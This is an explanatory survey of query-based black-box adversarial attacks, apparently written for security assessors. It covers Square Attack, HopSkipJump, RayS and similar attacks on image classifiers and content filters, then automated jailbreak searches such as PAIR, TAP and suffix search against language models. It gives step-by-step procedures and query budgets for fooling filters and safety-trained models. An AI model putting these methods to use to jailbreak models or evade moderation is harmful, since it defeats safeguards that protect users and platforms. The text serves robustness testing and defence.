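Random search attacks try changes to the input and keep those that help, without estimating a gradient. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced SimBA, which works through a list of mutually perpendicular directions in random order. In the simplest version, each direction is a single pixel value. According to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicle Technology* (2021), the attacker first adds a small step along the direction and keeps it if the probability of the correct class falls. Otherwise, the attacker tries the opposite step. Suppose the probability starts at 0.80, the first step raises it to 0.81 and the opposite step lowers it to 0.79. The attacker keeps the opposite step and moves on to the next direction.

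Because the directions are perpendicular, the attacker can calculate in advance how far the image can move from the original. According to *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), the squared ℓ2 distance after T steps of size ε is at most T × ε². With a step size of 0.2, the distance after 625 steps is therefore at most 5.

The choice of directions strongly affects how many queries an attack needs. According to *DP-TRAE* (2025), changing single pixels takes many queries. Its method, which protects photographs from automated recognition, changes blocks of neighbouring pixels together instead. Attacks can also use smooth wave patterns that spread across the whole image. *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) describes a version of SimBA that favours the broadest of these waves, which lower the model's confidence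 efficiently and leave the image looking much the same. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* itself suggests reducing the number of queries with better sets of directions and an adjustable step size.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, made random search much more efficient. An untargeted Square Attack tries to lower the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a classifier gives "skiing" 0.71 and "snow" 0.12, the margin is 0.59, and the attack has succeeded once the margin is negative. Under an ℓ∞ bound of ε, the attack runs as follows:

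1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel by either +ε or −ε, chosen at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. Its side length follows a fixed schedule, starting large and shrinking as the attack goes on.
3. For each colour channel, add either +2ε or −2ε to the whole square, then bring every value back within ε of the original image.
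4. Send the result to the model. Keep the square if the margin fell, and otherwise discard it. Repeat from step 2 until the model gives a wrong class or the budget runs out.

The doubling in step 3 lets a square reverse an earlier choice. For example, if a pixel value was originally 100, the bound is 8, and the current value is 92, adding 16 gives 108, the other end of the permitted range. Subtracting 16 gives 76, which the attacker brings back to 92, so the value doesn't change. Apart from values near black or white, every pixel value is therefore always as far from the original as the bound allows. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) also highlights the attack's constant use of the full bound.

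Squares work better than independent changes to single pixels because many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image. Each filter computes a weighted sum of a few neighbouring pixels. If a filter gives nine pixels a weight of 1 each and all nine become brighter by 4, its output rises by 36. If each pixel randomly becomes brighter or darker by 4, the changes mostly cancel and the output typically moves by about 12. Filters that detect edges also react to the sides of the square. Large squares make quick progress at the start, but later they would overwrite too many helpful changes, so the attack has to shrink them.

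Square Attack can also succeed where the gradient is misleading. Some defences use gradient masking, which makes a model's gradient nearly flat or erratic without removing the model's errors. Suppose a service rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels, about 0.067 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, before classifying the image. An NES attacker with a step of 0.001 sends pairs of images that are nearly identical after rounding, so the attacker learns little from the difference between their scores. With a bound of 0.05, Square Attack changes pixel values by 0.1 at a time, which is more than the gap between levels, so the score changes. Noise added to the scores is harder to get around, because the attacker may keep a square that only seemed to help.

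Andriushchenko and colleagues reported that, in untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers, Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier ℓ∞ attack. It outperformed the bandit attack, among others, and on some standard benchmarks it also beat white-box attacks that use the true gradient. Mahmood and Rathbun list ResNet-50, Inception v3 and VGG-16 among its targets.

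Gradient estimation can still be faster than Square Attack, because the 50 queries for an NES estimate do not depend on one another. An attacker can send them all at once, perhaps from several accounts. In Square Attack, each query builds on the result of the previous one. If a system takes a minute to reply, 231 rounds of NES take about four hours, while 5,000 successive Square Attack queries take about three and a half days.

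### Comparing the attacks under the same conditions

Query counts from the original papers are hard to compare because the papers used different models, bounds and budgets. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 score-based attacks under common rules. It used 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class, with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.03 or an ℓ2 bound of 3. Untargeted attacks had a budget of 10,000 queries. Targeted attacks had 100,000, because most of them would have failed on every image with the smaller budget. The ℓ∞ bound is stricter than the 0.05 used in the NES experiments, so a higher query count in *BlackboxBench* does not necessarily mean a worse method.

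Against ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier from 2015, Square Attack was the best random search method. SignHunter was the best gradient estimator. It estimates only the signs of the gradient, and it flips them for a whole region of the image at once instead of testing pixels one by one, which is also the main advantage of tiles and squares. Attacks that also used a surrogate model did better than both. However, *TransferBench*, a benchmark of transfer attacks, found that refining such attacks with queries brought little or no benefit in harder settings.

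The limit on the size of the change had a larger effect than the choice of attack. When Zheng and colleagues allowed a change of one brightness step out of 255, no attack did better than Square Attack, which succeeded on 31% of the images. With 32 steps, every attack reached 100% except NES, which reached 79%. An assessor should therefore decide how large a change would matter in practice before looking up a success rate. For example, a moderator who glances at thousands of pictures a day may not notice a change of 32 steps.

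Two newer target models, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, generally took more queries to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, and attacks on them succeeded less often. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to smoother boundaries between classes. Published query counts for older classifiers may therefore understate how many queries are needed to attack a newer one. The benchmark's website, SCLBD's *BlackboxBench*, has a public leaderboard with results for several models, with and without defences.

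### Why some images cost far more than others

Zheng and colleagues found images on which every attack failed or needed a very large number of queries. They drew maps of the classes around some of these images and found that the images lay far from any boundary, while easy images lay close to several. Each map shows only a flat slice through a space with many thousands of dimensions, so it is suggestive evidence at best, but the explanation fits the geometry. If scores change at a steady rate, the shortest ℓ2 distance to the boundary is

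distance = margin / steepest slope of the margin.

If an image has a margin of 0.4 and the margin can fall by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, the image is at least 4 units from the boundary. If the margin can fall by 0.4 per unit, the boundary may be only 1 unit away. A high score for the correct class does not prove that an image is hard to attack, because the score may fall steeply as the image changes.

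Distance only partly explains why NES fails. On some images where NES failed, a white-box attack found an adversarial example within the bound. If an assessor's query-based attack fails, that shows only that this attack did not succeed within the chosen query budget. A better attack or a larger budget might still find an adversarial example.

Small images can also be harder to attack. When Zheng and colleagues resized ImageNet pictures to between 32 and 400 pixels on each side, attacks on the smallest ones failed much more often. A smaller image has fewer pixel values to change, so the attacker has fewer directions to try and may lose the shortest route to the boundary. Finite differences take fewer queries on a small image because there are fewer slopes to measure, but the attacker may have to change the image more.

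Extra requirements on the adversarial image can raise the number of queries much further. Ilyas and colleagues made ten adversarial images that still worked when rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction. These took an average of 3.78 million queries each, about 150 times as many as their ordinary attacks on the same classifier, even though the limit on changes to the image was twice as large.

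Averages hide most of this variation. Suppose an attack needs 200 queries for each of nine images and 9,000 for a tenth. The mean is 1,080, which isn't close to the count for any image, and the median is 200. If the researchers had stopped at 5,000 queries, the tenth image would have counted as a failure and the mean over the successes would have been 200. A lower cap can therefore make an attack appear to need fewer queries. The published results for NES show a similar skew. The 2017 version of the paper gives a mean of 24,780 queries and the 2018 version a median of 11,550, for the same classifier, bound and success rate.

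The average query count for successful attacks can hide the effect of a defence too. Zheng and colleagues also attacked classifiers trained partly on adversarial examples. These attacks succeeded much less often, but the successful ones needed about as many queries as those against classifiers without this training.

Zheng and colleagues drew five different sets of 1,000 images and found that each attack's average query count was nearly the same across the sets, although the count varied widely between images of the same class. The average is therefore useful for ranking attacks but a poor predictor of how many queries one image will need. A spammer who can use any of a hundred banned pictures will pick the ones that turn out to need few queries, so the tenth of images with the lowest counts matters most for that threat. For someone who needs one particular picture to get through, the images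 that need many queries matter as well. An assessor can cover both cases by running the attack on the system's own images and plotting the share that succeeds within 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, with failed attacks counted in the total.

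## How attacks work from the decision alone

When a service returns only a label, most small changes to an input leave that label unchanged. The probability of "banned" may fall from 0.93 to 0.92, but the reply is still "blocked", so a finite-difference estimate of the slope is zero. Xu and colleagues point out that the label usually changes only when an input crosses the boundary between classes or moves close to it. An attacker therefore has to search in the narrow region around the boundary.

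An attacker can find a point on the decision boundary by starting with two inputs that have different labels. The label must change somewhere on the straight line between them, and the attacker can locate a change by bisection, which means testing the midpoint and keeping the half whose ends have different labels. Each query halves the remaining stretch, so ten queries locate a change to within 1/1,024 of the line's original length, however many pixels the image has.

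Bisection measures the distance to the boundary along only one line, and most of the effort goes into finding a direction where the boundary is close.

### What the attacks have in common

Decision-based attacks start from an image that already gets a wrong label and reduce its difference from the original, while score-based attacks usually start from the original itself. Debenedetti and colleagues divide each round into three phases, in which the attacker finds the decision boundary along the current direction, chooses a better direction, and decides how far to move in it.

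These attacks use two basic operations. A distance measurement is a full bisection, which takes ten queries or more. A check is a single query that shows whether a particular image gets a wrong label. The table shows how five attacks combine these operations. In it, n is the number of random directions the attacker tries per round, and m is the average number of step sizes. The last column comes from untargeted attacks on ResNet-50.

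| Attack | Operations per round | Share of queries spent on checks |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | n + 1 checks | 100% |
| OPT | n + m + 1 distance measurements | 2% |
| Sign-OPT | n checks, m + 1 distance measurements | 77% |
| HopSkipJump | n checks, 2 distance measurements | 93% |
| RayS | 1 check, then 1 distance measurement if the check succeeds | 36% |

### The Boundary Attack

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the first attack of this kind that worked on large image classifiers. The invented attack on an image filter in the first section was a simplified version of it. An untargeted attack starts from random noise that the model labels wrongly, while a targeted one starts from any picture of the target class.

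In each step, the attacker first moves the image in a random direction without changing its distance from the original. If the label is still wrong, the attacker moves the image slightly towards the original and tests it again. The attacker keeps this new image only if its label is also wrong.

The attacker also uses the replies to set the step size. A smooth boundary is nearly flat at small scales, so a small random sideways move from it ends on the wrong-label side about half the time. If far fewer than half of the moves end there, the steps are too large for the boundary to be treated as flat, and the attacker shortens them. The attacker adjusts the size of the move towards the original in the same way, and the attack has converged when that size is close to zero.

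With enough queries, the attack found changes about as small as those from white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, the median squared ℓ2 distance was less than half that of a leading white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner. The attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image to converge fully, averaged over 20 images. Brendel and colleagues note that it needs far fewer queries to find a change too small for people to see. In one targeted example, the image clearly looked like a cat after about 10,000 queries, but the model still classified it as a Dalmatian.

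### OPT and Sign-OPT

The Boundary Attack wastes information because the attacker discards every failed move. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) instead uses the labels to measure g(θ), the distance from the original image to the nearest wrongly labelled image in direction θ. A small change in θ usually changes g(θ) only slightly, even though the label changes abruptly, so the attacker can use the gradient estimates from the previous section to search for the direction with the smallest g(θ).

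To measure g(θ) for the first time, the attacker moves outwards in small steps until the label changes and then bisects the last step. Bisection alone could miss the nearest crossing if the line enters and leaves the wrong-label region several times. Later measurements start from the previous distance. The attacker then adds a small random change β·u to the direction and computes

estimate = [g(θ + β·u) − g(θ)]·u / β.

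This attack, later known as OPT, averages 20 such estimates before each move. Each estimate needs its own distance measurement, so the average can take hundreds of queries. The model does not need to have a gradient. Cheng and colleagues also used the attack on a classifier built from decision trees, whose output changes in jumps, and found barely visible adversarial changes within 30,000 queries.

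*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) showed that the attacker can skip most of these measurements. Suppose the boundary is 12 units away in the current direction. The attacker changes the direction slightly and tests the image 12 units along it. If the label is wrong, the boundary is closer in the new direction; otherwise, it is probably further away. The attacker learns from a single query whether the change helped, but not by how much.

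Sign-OPT tests 200 random turns this way, reverses those that increased the distance, and averages the results. On ResNet-50, with an ℓ2 bound of 3.0 and 30,000 queries per image, untargeted Sign-OPT succeeded on 50% of images, compared with 14% for OPT and 16.6% for the Boundary Attack. With 160,000 queries, the rates were 90%, 34% and 41.6%, respectively.

### HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, also used many one-bit replies, but applied the random changes to an image on the boundary instead of to a direction from the original. The attacker bisects to an image x very close to the boundary, then draws B random directions u₁ to u_B, each of length 1, and tests x moved a small distance δ along each. The reply φ counts as +1 if the label is wrong, which is what the attacker wants, and −1 if it is right. The estimate is

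(1/B) × sum over the B directions of φ(x + δ·u_b)·u_b.

This average approximates the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. Every random direction has one part along the normal and one part along the boundary. If the boundary is flat, only the part along the normal affects the reply. A direction that points into the right-label region is multiplied by −1, which reverses it, so the parts along the normal all point the same way and add up. The parts along the boundary are equally likely to point in opposite directions, so they tend to cancel.

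Suppose an image has two pixel values and the boundary is a vertical line with the wrong-label region to its right, so the normal is (1, 0). The attacker draws three directions:

| Direction | Reply | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | +1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | −1 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −1 | (0.6, −0.8) |

The average is about (0.67, −0.2), which is 17 degrees from the true normal. A real image needs many more directions because it has many more pixel values. For B directions, d pixel values and a flat boundary, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the normal is typically about √(2B/(πd)). With 100 directions and 150,528 values, that is 0.02. An attacker who could measure the exact slope along each of the same directions would get about 0.026. Reducing each slope to one bit therefore loses little, provided the attacker is already at the boundary.

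The attacker then moves the image along the estimated normal, further into the wrong-label region, and runs a binary search along the line from there back to the original to find a new boundary image, usually closer to the original than the last one. The first step is as long as the current distance to the original, and each later step is a smaller fraction of the distance at that point. The attacker halves any step that ends on the right-label side. The attacker tests 100 directions in the first round and more in later rounds, and can send each round's batch of queries at once, as with NES.

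The method assumes that the boundary is smooth close up. More exactly, Chen and colleagues assume that the gradient of the margin changes at a limited rate, L, and is not zero at the boundary. If G is the steepness of the margin at x, the cosine similarity between the expected estimate and the true normal is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8G²).

Halving δ cuts the possible error from curvature to a quarter. The formula also contains d², so the attacker has to make δ smaller for larger images. Chen and colleagues set δ to the current distance from the original image, divided by d.

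Such a small δ requires a very precise starting point. If x lies too far inside the wrong-label region, all 100 test images get the same label and the attacker learns nothing about the normal. With the standard ℓ2 settings, each bisection for an image with 150,528 values therefore takes about 26 queries instead of ten. The attacker also subtracts the average reply from each reply. If 80 of the 100 replies are +1, their average is 0.6, so each +1 becomes 0.4 and each −1 becomes −1.6. The rarer reply then counts for more, which makes the estimate less noisy.

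### RayS

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) introduced an attack for ℓ∞ bounds that doesn't estimate gradients. Under such a bound, the best changes usually move every pixel value by the full amount allowed, so the attacker only has to choose whether to raise or lower each value. For an image with d values, that still leaves 2^d combinations, far too many to try.

The attacker starts with all plus signs and measures the distance to the boundary. The attacker then reverses the signs in one large block of the image and uses one query to test the new pattern at the shortest distance found so far. If the label is still correct, the new pattern is no better and the attacker drops it. Otherwise, the attacker keeps the pattern and bisects to find its shorter distance. After trying every block, the attacker splits the blocks into smaller ones and repeats. Large blocks help for the same reason as the squares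 in Square Attack.

RayS makes quick progress, but Debenedetti and colleagues found that it failed to reach very small changes to the picture and that HopSkipJump did better when the attacker could make many more queries. This limit may not matter to an attacker who only needs the picture to pass a quick look.

### How far the cost has fallen

Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that the Boundary Attack needed over 100,000 queries to reliably find small changes, and that later attacks cut this number by a factor of 10 to 1,000. The results below are all for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with ImageNet images.

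| Attack | Distance reached | Queries per image | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Average ℓ2 of 3.8 | 260,797 | Cheng and colleagues (2018) |
| OPT | Average ℓ2 of 3.1 | 237,342 | Cheng and colleagues (2018) |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 of 3.0 or less for half the images | 30,000 | Cheng and colleagues (2019) |
| HopSkipJump | Median ℓ2 of 2.3 | 5,000 | Chen and colleagues |
| RayS | Median ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 328 | Debenedetti and colleagues |

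The figure for RayS is not directly comparable with the others. If every pixel value changes by 8/255, the ℓ2 distance is about 12, roughly five times the distance in the HopSkipJump row. The older attacks also need far fewer queries under a looser bound. Debenedetti and colleagues found that reaching a median ℓ2 distance of 10 took 4,555 queries with the Boundary Attack, 2,873 with Sign-OPT and 1,752 with HopSkipJump. An assessor should plan for thousands or tens of thousands of queries if the attack can make only tiny changes, but hundreds may be enough if it can change the whole picture faintly.

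Targeted attacks need more queries. In ImageNet experiments by Chen and colleagues, untargeted HopSkipJump reached a median ℓ2 distance of 9.75 after 1,000 queries. The targeted version was still at 38.79 after 5,000 queries and reached 10.95 only after 20,000. One reason is that the attacker starts from an arbitrary picture of the target class, and the search can get stuck near a poor solution.

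### Comparing directions without locating the boundary

RayS still spends most of its queries on bisection. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) observed in *ADBA* that an attacker can tell which of two directions is better without knowing the exact distance for either. The attacker can test both directions at the same distance, and if only one image gets a wrong label, its direction is better.

Suppose the best distance so far is 0.20 and the attacker tries two new directions. The boundary lies at 0.08 in the first and 0.13 in the second, but the attacker doesn't know this. It queries one image in each direction at distance 0.20. Both get wrong labels, so both directions are improvements. It then queries both directions at 0.10, and only the image in the first direction gets a wrong label. The attacker keeps that direction, records 0.10 as its distance and moves on after four queries. If both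 images had received the right label at 0.20, the attacker would have dropped both directions after two queries.

The best distance to test is one that gives each direction an even chance of reaching the decision boundary within it. If the two directions' boundary distances are independent, such a test separates the directions half the time, so the attacker needs two tests on average, or four queries. The improved version, ADBA-md, chooses the test distance using a typical distribution of boundary distances that Wang and colleagues estimated in advance. It averaged between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per round on six ImageNet classifiers, while a RayS bisection took about ten. Each round made less progress, so the attack needed more rounds, but it still used fewer queries overall.

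In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries, ADBA-md succeeded on 99.5% of images with a median of 273 queries. RayS succeeded on 98.8% with a median of 721, more than twice the 328 queries in the table above. The bound was looser here, so the target model or the settings probably made the attack harder. The results for HopSkipJump differ even more. Wang and colleagues report a success rate of 12.7%, whereas Chen and colleagues kept the perturbation within 0.017 for more than half of their images after 5,000 queries. Before relying on an attack's failure, an assessor should check that their copy of the attack can reproduce a published success.

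Other recent attacks keep the distance measurements and improve the choice of direction. Liu and colleagues estimate the signs of the gradient more efficiently, and Xu and colleagues make the search over directions converge faster. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses gradients from surrogate models as first guesses and combines them with random directions. Zheng and colleagues rank CISA first among the decision-based attacks in *BlackboxBench*, but the benchmark covers only methods published up to 2023.

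### When rounding stops an attack

Researchers often test attacks on a model they run themselves, where an image can contain pixel values such as 0.4031276. Most real services accept ordinary image files, in which each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so neighbouring values are about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 255 steps separate black from white, so bisection along a direction that changes every pixel equally gives no new information after about eight queries.

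Rounding badly weakens HopSkipJump. For an image with 150,528 values at an ℓ2 distance of 10 from the original, the standard settings give a δ of about 0.00007. Spread over the whole image, this changes a typical value by less than a millionth. After rounding, a test image differs from the starting image in a few values at most. Nearly all 100 replies are the same, so the estimated direction is useless and the distance stops falling.

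On a chart of distance against queries, this looks just like a robust model, because the curve flattens far from the original. An assessor can recognise the problem by looking at the replies within each batch. If nearly all of them agree, the test step is too small or the starting point is too far from the boundary. The assessor should then round every image before sending it, use a coarser bisection and increase δ until the replies are more evenly split.

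Rounding can also make a model look weaker than it is. HopSkipJump leaves its final image extremely close to the boundary, and saving that image as an ordinary file rounds its pixel values, which moves it by an ℓ2 distance of about 0.4. This can easily move the image back to the side where the model labels it correctly, so an attack counts as a success only if the saved file still gets the wrong label.

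Debenedetti and colleagues ran RayS against a commercial detector of sexual images. They limited the bisection to steps of 1/255, so the attacker could detect an improvement only if a new pattern shortened the distance by at least one step. RayS reached a median ℓ∞ distance of 32/255 after 225 queries, four times the distance it had reached on ResNet-50 after 328. Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that rounding caused the larger distance, though the detector may also have been harder to fool. The changes to the images were noticeable but left the content recognisable. Many of the queries in such attacks get flagged, and many are nearly identical, so a service that monitors for either could have stopped the attack sooner.

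### Unknown preprocessing

Many services crop, resize or compress an image before passing it to the model. If an attacker doesn't know this, most of each change may never reach the model. Suppose a service shrinks a colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 224 by 224. The attacker searches among 3 million values, but the model receives only 150,528. The formula for HopSkipJump's accuracy implies that the attacker needs about 20 times as many random directions for an equally good estimate. If the service crops the edges, changes there have no effect.

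In a test, the attack makes slow progress on every image, which an assessor could easily attribute to a smoother or more distant boundary. A better-informed attacker would find out the model's input size and search among images of that size. An assessor with access to the service's code should do the same, then send the finished image through the full service.

In the first tests on commercial models, Brendel and colleagues attacked two Clarifai models, one for brand names and one for celebrities, using only the top name returned. For some pictures, the changes were as small as on ImageNet classifiers, but for most, the mean squared change was at least 10,000 times larger, and the noise was sometimes slightly visible. The models may have been more robust, or the service may have processed the images in a way that hindered the attack, but the results don't show which.

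### Random or changing replies

A wrong reply during bisection can send the attacker into the half of the line that doesn't contain the boundary, which wastes every later query in that search. If each reply has a 10% chance of being wrong, a ten-query bisection has about a 35% chance of getting every reply right. Sending each image five times and taking the majority raises this to about 92%, but takes five times as many queries. Close to the boundary, the two labels may be almost equally likely, so even many repetitions may not show which side the image is on.

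Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump against a defence that classifies many randomly altered copies of an image and returns the most common label. The attack became unstable because bisection couldn't locate the boundary precisely. They made the bisection coarser, and with 2,000 queries the attack then succeeded on 82% of handwritten digits within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3. Judging the defence by the first, unstable runs would have greatly overstated its robustness. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts HopSkipJump to classifiers whose outputs are random.

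If the model's decisions are partly random, the attack progresses unevenly and some adversarial examples fail when the assessor sends them again. To check for randomness, the assessor should repeatedly send an image near the decision boundary rather than the original image, which may be so clear a case that it gets the same label every time.

A service may also change its model during an attack. An image that was just across the boundary may then be well on the wrong side of it, so every small variation gets blocked. To a tester, this looks as if the attack has reached its limit. Resending the current best image at regular intervals reveals the change, and the attacker can then return to an earlier image and continue.

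### Telling real robustness from a failed attack

Decision-based attacks can expose false robustness because they don't need the model's gradient. Defensive distillation trains a model to give such extreme probabilities that its gradient almost vanishes. In tests by Brendel and colleagues, a simple white-box attack failed completely against distilled models, but the Boundary Attack still found small adversarial changes. Chen and colleagues' HopSkipJump attack fooled a distilled model on 86% of handwritten digits within 1,000 queries, at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3. Chen and Gu found that some defended models were up to 28 percentage points less accurate under RayS than under a standard white-box attack.

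A low success rate is stronger evidence of robustness when very different attacks produce similar results. On a digit classifier trained on adversarial examples, HopSkipJump succeeded on 11% of images within the same bound, even with 50,000 queries. A white-box attack that used the true gradient succeeded on 7.4%. An assessor who has only query access can't make that comparison, but can run the same attack through the same rounding and preprocessing on a public model known to be easy to fool. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the real system is weak evidence that the system is robust.

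## How attacks search over text prompts

Attacks on image classifiers change the input in small steps, which text does not allow. A language model reads its input as tokens from a fixed list. An attacker can only replace one token with another, and a single replacement may change the answer completely or not at all. There are also far too many combinations to try. With a list of 30,000 tokens, a string of 25 has about 10¹¹² possible versions.

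Success is also harder to recognise, because a reply that opens by agreeing may contain nothing useful. Automated attacks use a judge to decide whether an attempt has succeeded. The judge is usually another model that the attacker runs, so calls to it do not count as queries to the target. Randomness in a model's replies also makes any single result less reliable. However, text attacks are easier to reuse, because a prompt that works for one harmful request often works for others, while an adversarial image usually gets only one picture past a filter.

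### Replacing words to fool a classifier

The text attacks closest to those on images target classifiers that return probabilities. TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK, two well-known examples, first look for the words that matter most to the classifier and then alter them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, find these words by deleting each one in turn:

influence of a word = probability of the correct class with the word − probability without it.

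If the model gives the original label a probability of 0.92 for the full sentence and 0.55 without one of its words, that word has an influence of 0.37 and is a good candidate to replace. The attacker tries several replacements for each influential word, keeps whichever lowers the probability most, and stops when the label changes. Researchers report the share of words changed and a measure of how similar the original and altered texts are in meaning, instead of a perturbation bound.

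Chen, Zhang and colleagues also trained a network to propose the replacements. They rewarded it when the target's confidence in the correct class fell and the text kept its meaning. Against classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, the attack reduced accuracy to about 2% within 20 queries per text. This excludes the training queries, which cost little because the researchers ran the classifier themselves. An attacker who could train only against a live service would have to pay for the training queries too.

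### Random search guided by token probabilities

If a language model returns token probabilities, an attacker can search much as Square Attack does. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, used this loop:

1. Put the request into a template, which is a fixed text with a gap for it, and add a suffix of 25 tokens.
2. Change a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix.
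3. Send the prompt and read the probability that the answer will begin with a word of agreement, such as "Sure".
4. Keep the change if that probability rose, and otherwise undo it. Repeat up to 10,000 times.

An attacker who sees a token's probability rise from 0.1% to 0.2% can keep the change that caused it, even though the model would almost certainly still refuse and the text would not show the rise. With templates adapted to each model, the search succeeded on all 50 requests against several Llama models, Gemma and GPT-4o, as judged by GPT-4. Anthropic's Claude models did not return token probabilities, so the researchers attacked them in other ways, such as reusing prompts found on GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI has since stopped returning these probabilities for its strongest models.

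### Letting a model rewrite the prompt

Other attacks need only the text of the reply. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which one language model attacks another. The attacker model receives a goal and writes a prompt for the target. A judge assesses the target's reply, and the attacker model then uses the prompt, reply and verdict to explain what to improve and write a new version. The target receives each version in a new conversation. A written refusal helps the attacker model more than a bare "blocked" because it can show which part of the request to rephrase.

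Chao and colleagues ran 30 such conversations in parallel, with up to three attempts in each, so a request could take at most 90 queries. PAIR succeeded on 48% of 100 requests against GPT-4, averaging 23.7 queries per success. It succeeded on 88% against Vicuna, an open model with little safety training, but only 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) describes a more selective search called TAP, or Tree of Attacks with Pruning. In each round, the attacker model writes four new versions of every surviving prompt. A second model discards versions that no longer ask for what the original prompt did, before they use up a query. The attacker sends the rest to the target, the second model scores the replies from 1 to 10, and the ten best prompts go on to the next round. The search ends when a reply scores 10 or after ten rounds.

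Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of 50 requests with an average of 22.5 queries. When the attacker model wrote only one version at a time, success fell to 48%, even though the researchers repeated the whole search 40 times to compensate. Without the check for off-topic prompts, the average rose to 55.4 queries and success fell to 72%. Success fell partly because off-topic prompts can fill all ten places and push out the useful ones.

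A surrogate can reduce the number of queries here too. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that a few parts of a prompt cause most refusals and that different models largely agree on which prompts to refuse. Its attack uses an open model to locate those parts and rewrites only them. The attack succeeded on 84% of requests to GPT-4o within 25 queries.

### Training the attacker

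PAIR and TAP use an attacker model without training it further. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead trained one by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For each case, the attacker model had 32 separate sessions of five attempts each, or 160 queries in total. Against one defence, its first prompts all failed. Partway through training, it found a few that partly worked, then improved quickly.

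A trained attacker maximises whatever the score measures. In one experiment, the attacker model learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the attacks by hand. Their scores also used the probability that the target assigned to a particular answer, so this version of the attack needed access to more than the reply text, though in principle a judge's score of the text is enough.

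| Search | What the attacker changes | What the target has to return |
|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | Single words | Probability of the correct class |
| Guided random search | A suffix after the request | Probability of the answer's first token |
| PAIR and TAP | The whole prompt | Text of the reply |
| Surrogate-guided rewriting | The parts that cause refusals | Text of the reply |
| Trained attacker | The whole prompt | Text of the reply, ideally with probabilities |

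### What ten queries can achieve

Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, published in October, give the attacker model a more detailed assessment of each reply. An evaluation model estimates whether the target engaged with the request and how relevant, specific and complete the answer was. The attack then computes

score = probability that the target engaged × specificity.

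A reply that certainly complies but has a specificity of 0.2 scores 0.2. Six searches share the query budget. When a search improves on its best score and the target is engaging with the request, the attacker model tries to improve whichever is weaker, specificity or completeness. Otherwise it tries a different strategy, and once it has tried them all, it restarts from the best attempt across all six searches.

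With ten queries per request, the attack succeeded 89.8% of the time on average across ten settings, which paired each of five small open models from 2023 and 2024 with each of two sets of 100 requests. TAP averaged 79.8%. A classifier from HarmBench, a public jailbreak benchmark, scored both attacks. Among small commercial models, the success rate was 78% for GPT-4.1 mini, 66% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 19% for Claude Haiku 5.5. With forty queries, the rate for Claude Haiku 5.5 rose to 31%. Tan and colleagues did not test any of the companies' largest models.

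These numbers also depend on the attacker's model, Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that was already old. When the researchers replaced it with the weaker Vicuna, TAP's success rate on one target fell from 76% to 32%, while their own attack's fell from 86% to 78%. A real attacker could use a much stronger open model, so ten queries may achieve more than they did in these experiments.

Filtering the replies with Llama Guard, a published safety classifier, reduced the new attack's success rate on the same target from 86% to 28%. But Tan and colleagues applied the filter only after the search had finished. An attacker who searched against the filtered system could have learned from which replies were blocked.

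### Comparing attacks under common rules

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (September 2026), Luo and Han tested 19 attacks on the same 100 requests. They sorted the attacks into groups, gave each group a fixed query budget, and counted a request as a success if any attempt within the budget worked. They also measured the effect of repeating the plain request.

| Attack | Query budget | Vicuna | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
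|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, repeated | 80 | 98% | 11% | 9% |
| TAP | 80 | 75% | 36% | 17% |
| ReNeLLM, in which a model rewrites the request | 80 | 91% | 87% | 12% |
| SeqBreak, which uses fixed disguises | 36 | 100% | 98% | 60% |

On Vicuna, repeating the request worked better than TAP, so a high success rate on such a weakly protected model is poor evidence that a search method works well. On both commercial models, fixed disguises beat the searches while using fewer than half as many queries. An assessor who tests only search attacks could therefore miss the attack that needs the fewest queries.

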